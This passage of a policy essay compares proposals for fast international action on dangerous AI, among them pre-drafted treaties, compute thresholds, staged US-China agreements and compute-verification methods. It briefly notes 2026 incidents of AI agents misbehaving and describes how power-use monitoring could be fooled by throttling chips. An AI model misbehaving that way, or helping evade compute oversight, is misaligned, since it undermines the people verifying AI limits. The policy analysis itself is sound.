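In the resolution, the Council "decides" that states shall freeze assets, but only "calls upon" them to share intelligence, join the 1999 convention and report on their progress within 90 days. The binding duty was in place after 17 days, but the measures took effect later because governments first had to pass laws and instruct their banks.

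The Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto its decisions. All five wanted Resolution 1373. In 1948, however, the Soviet Union vetoed the American plan for atomic energy, and Russia vetoed three resolutions on Syria before it accepted the chemical weapons deal. The Council could therefore act quickly against a dangerous AI project in a country without powerful friends, but it can't impose limits on the United States or China.

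### Draft agreements for AI

Preparing the text of an agreement in advance saves drafting time in a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues propose that governments prepare such texts for an AI crisis. Diplomats would agree now on a draft's scope and main duties, and divide it into parts that leaders could combine to suit the crisis. The hardest questions about enforcement and funding could wait until leaders decided to use the text.

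One example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States had a draft ready years earlier. The draft helped once governments wanted a deal, but countries first proposed such an amendment in 2009 and took seven years to agree on one, even though a text was available.

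The paper's other proposals would shorten the time before negotiations begin. One is for governments to give their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in a crisis. Another is for national laws with trigger conditions. Once a trigger was met, officials could demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its system, subject to the courts. In the European exercises, officials lost time because they had no such trigger. A government could pass such a law without waiting for any other country.

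Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that sets a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Developers who exceed it would have to accept audits, and if the safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the project. States would negotiate and ratify the treaty beforehand, so that such a finding could start a pause without further negotiations.

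Much therefore depends on the finding, which a company or its government could dispute because, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, no tests can yet certify a model as safe. The proposals they review also set very different thresholds for regulation, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

Finke proposes that members limit computation immediately, then take up to five years to agree on when they could safely relax the limit. A new organisation would propose the conditions. If members couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention instead postponed the restrictions themselves, which Finke thinks would be too slow for AI.

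Finke's plan leaves a difficult scientific question out of the first negotiation. In Fearon's model, a short-term agreement should also be easier to reach than a permanent one. Members could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The fastest builders have taken about that long to put up a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

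The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings.

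They also describe one way that states could reach this agreement in stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force and other countries join.

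The channel the two governments announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, though they haven't promised the reports or the announcements. Under the draft, a council initially made up of only the United States and China could amend the agreement without new ratifications by any other country. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

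*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that some institutions need to be designed early because people won't think or hold meetings any faster when technology speeds up. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

MacAskill has also proposed a convention for this period. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts decided that AI had reached an agreed threshold. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, and the convention would spend the month drafting treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources and other problems.

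Setting the trigger in advance would save the time that governments usually spend deciding whether to meet. A month is still very short for negotiating an agreement, since even the modest treaties after Chernobyl took five months. The pause would also use up part of America's lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. MacAskill suggests that delegates could extend the meeting, and that a known date or threshold would encourage researchers to prepare proposals for it.

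### Fewer countries

Several of these plans begin with a small group because a few governments can agree faster than many. The best evidence for this is Moser and Rose's study of trade talks. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to treaties already in force, where two governments can revise a threshold more easily than 190 can.

An agreement among a small group of countries doesn't bind the rest. By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A small group could use that time to recruit other countries, but it would need something to offer them or threaten them with. The draft lists trade sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort it allows sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities, even in countries that never joined.

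Missing countries matter less when the harm adds up gradually, as with sulphur, than when a single project could cause a catastrophe.

### Why inspections may take longest to prepare

Even if governments signed one of these drafts tomorrow, they would need to verify that everyone was complying, and much of that verification depends on equipment that nobody can buy yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long several verification methods would take to prepare.

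| Method | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately |
| Software recognises forbidden work from chips' power use and data traffic | Under 2 years of research, then months to years to make the equipment |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 years, including the time to replace enough old chips |
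| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| A data centre whose equipment both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |

These estimates were rough judgements from November 2024. If they still hold, new chips begun in December 2026 would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. If work started only after a treaty was signed at the end of 2030, Guest's central estimate, the chips might not be ready until late 2035. The follow-up forecast that used Guest's estimate allowed only 6 to 12 months to get oversight working, which is plausible for visiting inspectors but much too short for new chips.

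Inspectors could start at once if both sides let them in, but China is unwilling to let outsiders near its most secret models. Methods that take longer to set up are meant to reveal less. For example, inspectors might be able to use a secure processor to confirm that a chip was doing permitted work without seeing the model.

Some of the cheaper methods would be easy to fool. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which chips work at 40 per cent of their capacity when they train a model and 20 per cent when they run one. A government could make training look like running a model by slowing the chips to 20 per cent. Training would take twice as long, but a determined government might accept the delay.

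Delay also makes the inspectors' job bigger, because inspectors who begin later have to watch smaller data centres, and there are more of those. At the rate of progress that the report cites, each year developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to produce an equally capable model. A model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

States can start this work before they agree on limits. While they negotiate, they could track chip sales, pay for prototype equipment and practise inspections at a few data centres whose owners volunteer. Much of the equipment would also help enforce national laws.

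### Gaining time

Instead of responding faster, countries could gain time by identifying dangers earlier. The map of dangerous technologies that Ćirković proposes would help if researchers could use it to identify a danger years before anyone could build it, as biologists did with mirror bacteria. The map would show which inventions each technology depends on, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. To make it, researchers could combine patent records, expert surveys and computer simulations, methods that engineers have already used to compare aerospace technologies.

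Ćirković argues that a map of possible inventions can be useful without covering all of them, just as a good car mechanic can work without knowing every part of a car, as long as they know what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail. People have also been wrong to call things impossible. Orville Wright, for example, supposedly said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

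A mechanic, though, has learned from thousands of broken cars, and nobody has comparable experience of civilisations ruined by their inventions. If Wright really made that prediction, it also shows how badly an inventor can forecast his own field. A partial map could still be useful, especially for technologies that need rare materials or several separate breakthroughs, because those give more warning signs.

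Slowing the hazard itself is more direct, but limits can become less effective over time. Suppose states limited training to 10²⁴ operations and algorithms kept improving threefold a year. After two years, developers could achieve as much within the limit as they could with nine times as many operations at the start, and after four years, 81 times as many. States would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does both, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research, since ideas are easier to hide than a building full of chips.

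### Rules made too early

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, people can change the technology fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, applies to every draft in this section. For instance, a limit based on training computation could fail to cover a danger that comes from how people use a model after it is trained.

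The usual way to handle uncertainty about a future danger is to make the rules easy to revise. The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten cuts as the science improved, and the US government relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting the safety institutes change the threshold themselves. But quick changes can also introduce mistakes, and they give the governments bound by the rules less chance to object.

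Standing powers are also open to abuse. Resolution 1373 required every state to punish terrorist acts without defining terrorism, so each government could decide who counted as a terrorist. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce the risk of human extinction and could even increase it. Ćirković thinks that many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation are products of totalitarian ideas or oppression. If so, heavy policing could create some of the people it was meant to catch. He illustrates this with a character from a novel, which isn't evidence of how often it happens.

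Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the current race creates more. Chatham House's proposal limits emergency powers through courts, transparency and narrow triggers. An expiry date would also help, because a government would have to justify renewing its powers. The study by Bearce and colleagues suggests that an expiry date might speed up the talks too.

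These arrangements don't prevent false alarms. Several European governments had signed contracts for flu vaccine that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. The contracts worked as planned when WHO declared one for swine flu in June 2009, but the disease proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. MacAskill's panel could similarly call a pause too early, or it could wait for a dramatic leap while smaller dangers built up.

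How much evidence of a danger governments need before acting depends on how expensive the action is compared with the loss it would prevent. If a preparation costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth making when the chance of the danger is above 1 per cent. If it costs $30 million, the chance has to be above 30 per cent. Drafting an agreement or setting up a phone line between two capitals is closer to the first case. A long halt to AI development is closer to the second, so governments would want much better evidence before starting one.

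### Reasons to wait

Hanson doubts Bostrom's remedy of stronger policing and global governance, and also its timing. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he warns that relying too heavily on governance has its own risks. Those risks are a good reason to be wary of a world government, but a much weaker reason to oppose a hotline or a pool of trained inspectors.

Robin Hanson's objection to the timing is harder to answer. In a 2019 interview, summarised in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could spend the resources on something else in the meantime. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that anything big had to be coordinated in advance.

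The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because AI agents misbehaved in visible ways before they caused a catastrophe. But a warning sign is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Waiting for better information could be reasonable for a short text that diplomats can draft in weeks, but not for secure chips, which engineers need two to five years to develop and get into data centres.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that states will ever have reason to agree in advance. Like Chatham House, Leicht thinks a treaty offers too little to the United States or China. Most other countries have neither leverage nor much expertise. Leicht thinks better drafting can't fix this. The naval powers kept building warships for years after the First World War, and signed a treaty in 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had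 little need for more ships.

Leicht adds that early agreements may not survive, because governments will reconsider what they were willing to give up whenever they realise that AI matters more than they had thought. Presidents will take over from junior officials and distrust the deals those officials made. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law about products and almost failed after AI became a major political issue.

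The Act did pass, however. Uncertainty can also make an early deal easier, because a government that doesn't know who will win a race has some reason to want protection for the losers. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, which required little of them. Leicht's argument is strongest against binding limits on the leading companies, which nobody has yet offered either government enough to accept.

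Leicht advises researchers to prepare for the crisis meeting by writing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt separately in a late-night meeting, and by helping countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar learn enough about AI to mediate. Chatham House recommends something similar, although Leicht expects many small agreements instead of one large one. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger in one country and won the support of the United States, Russia and China, though the United States left it less than three years later.
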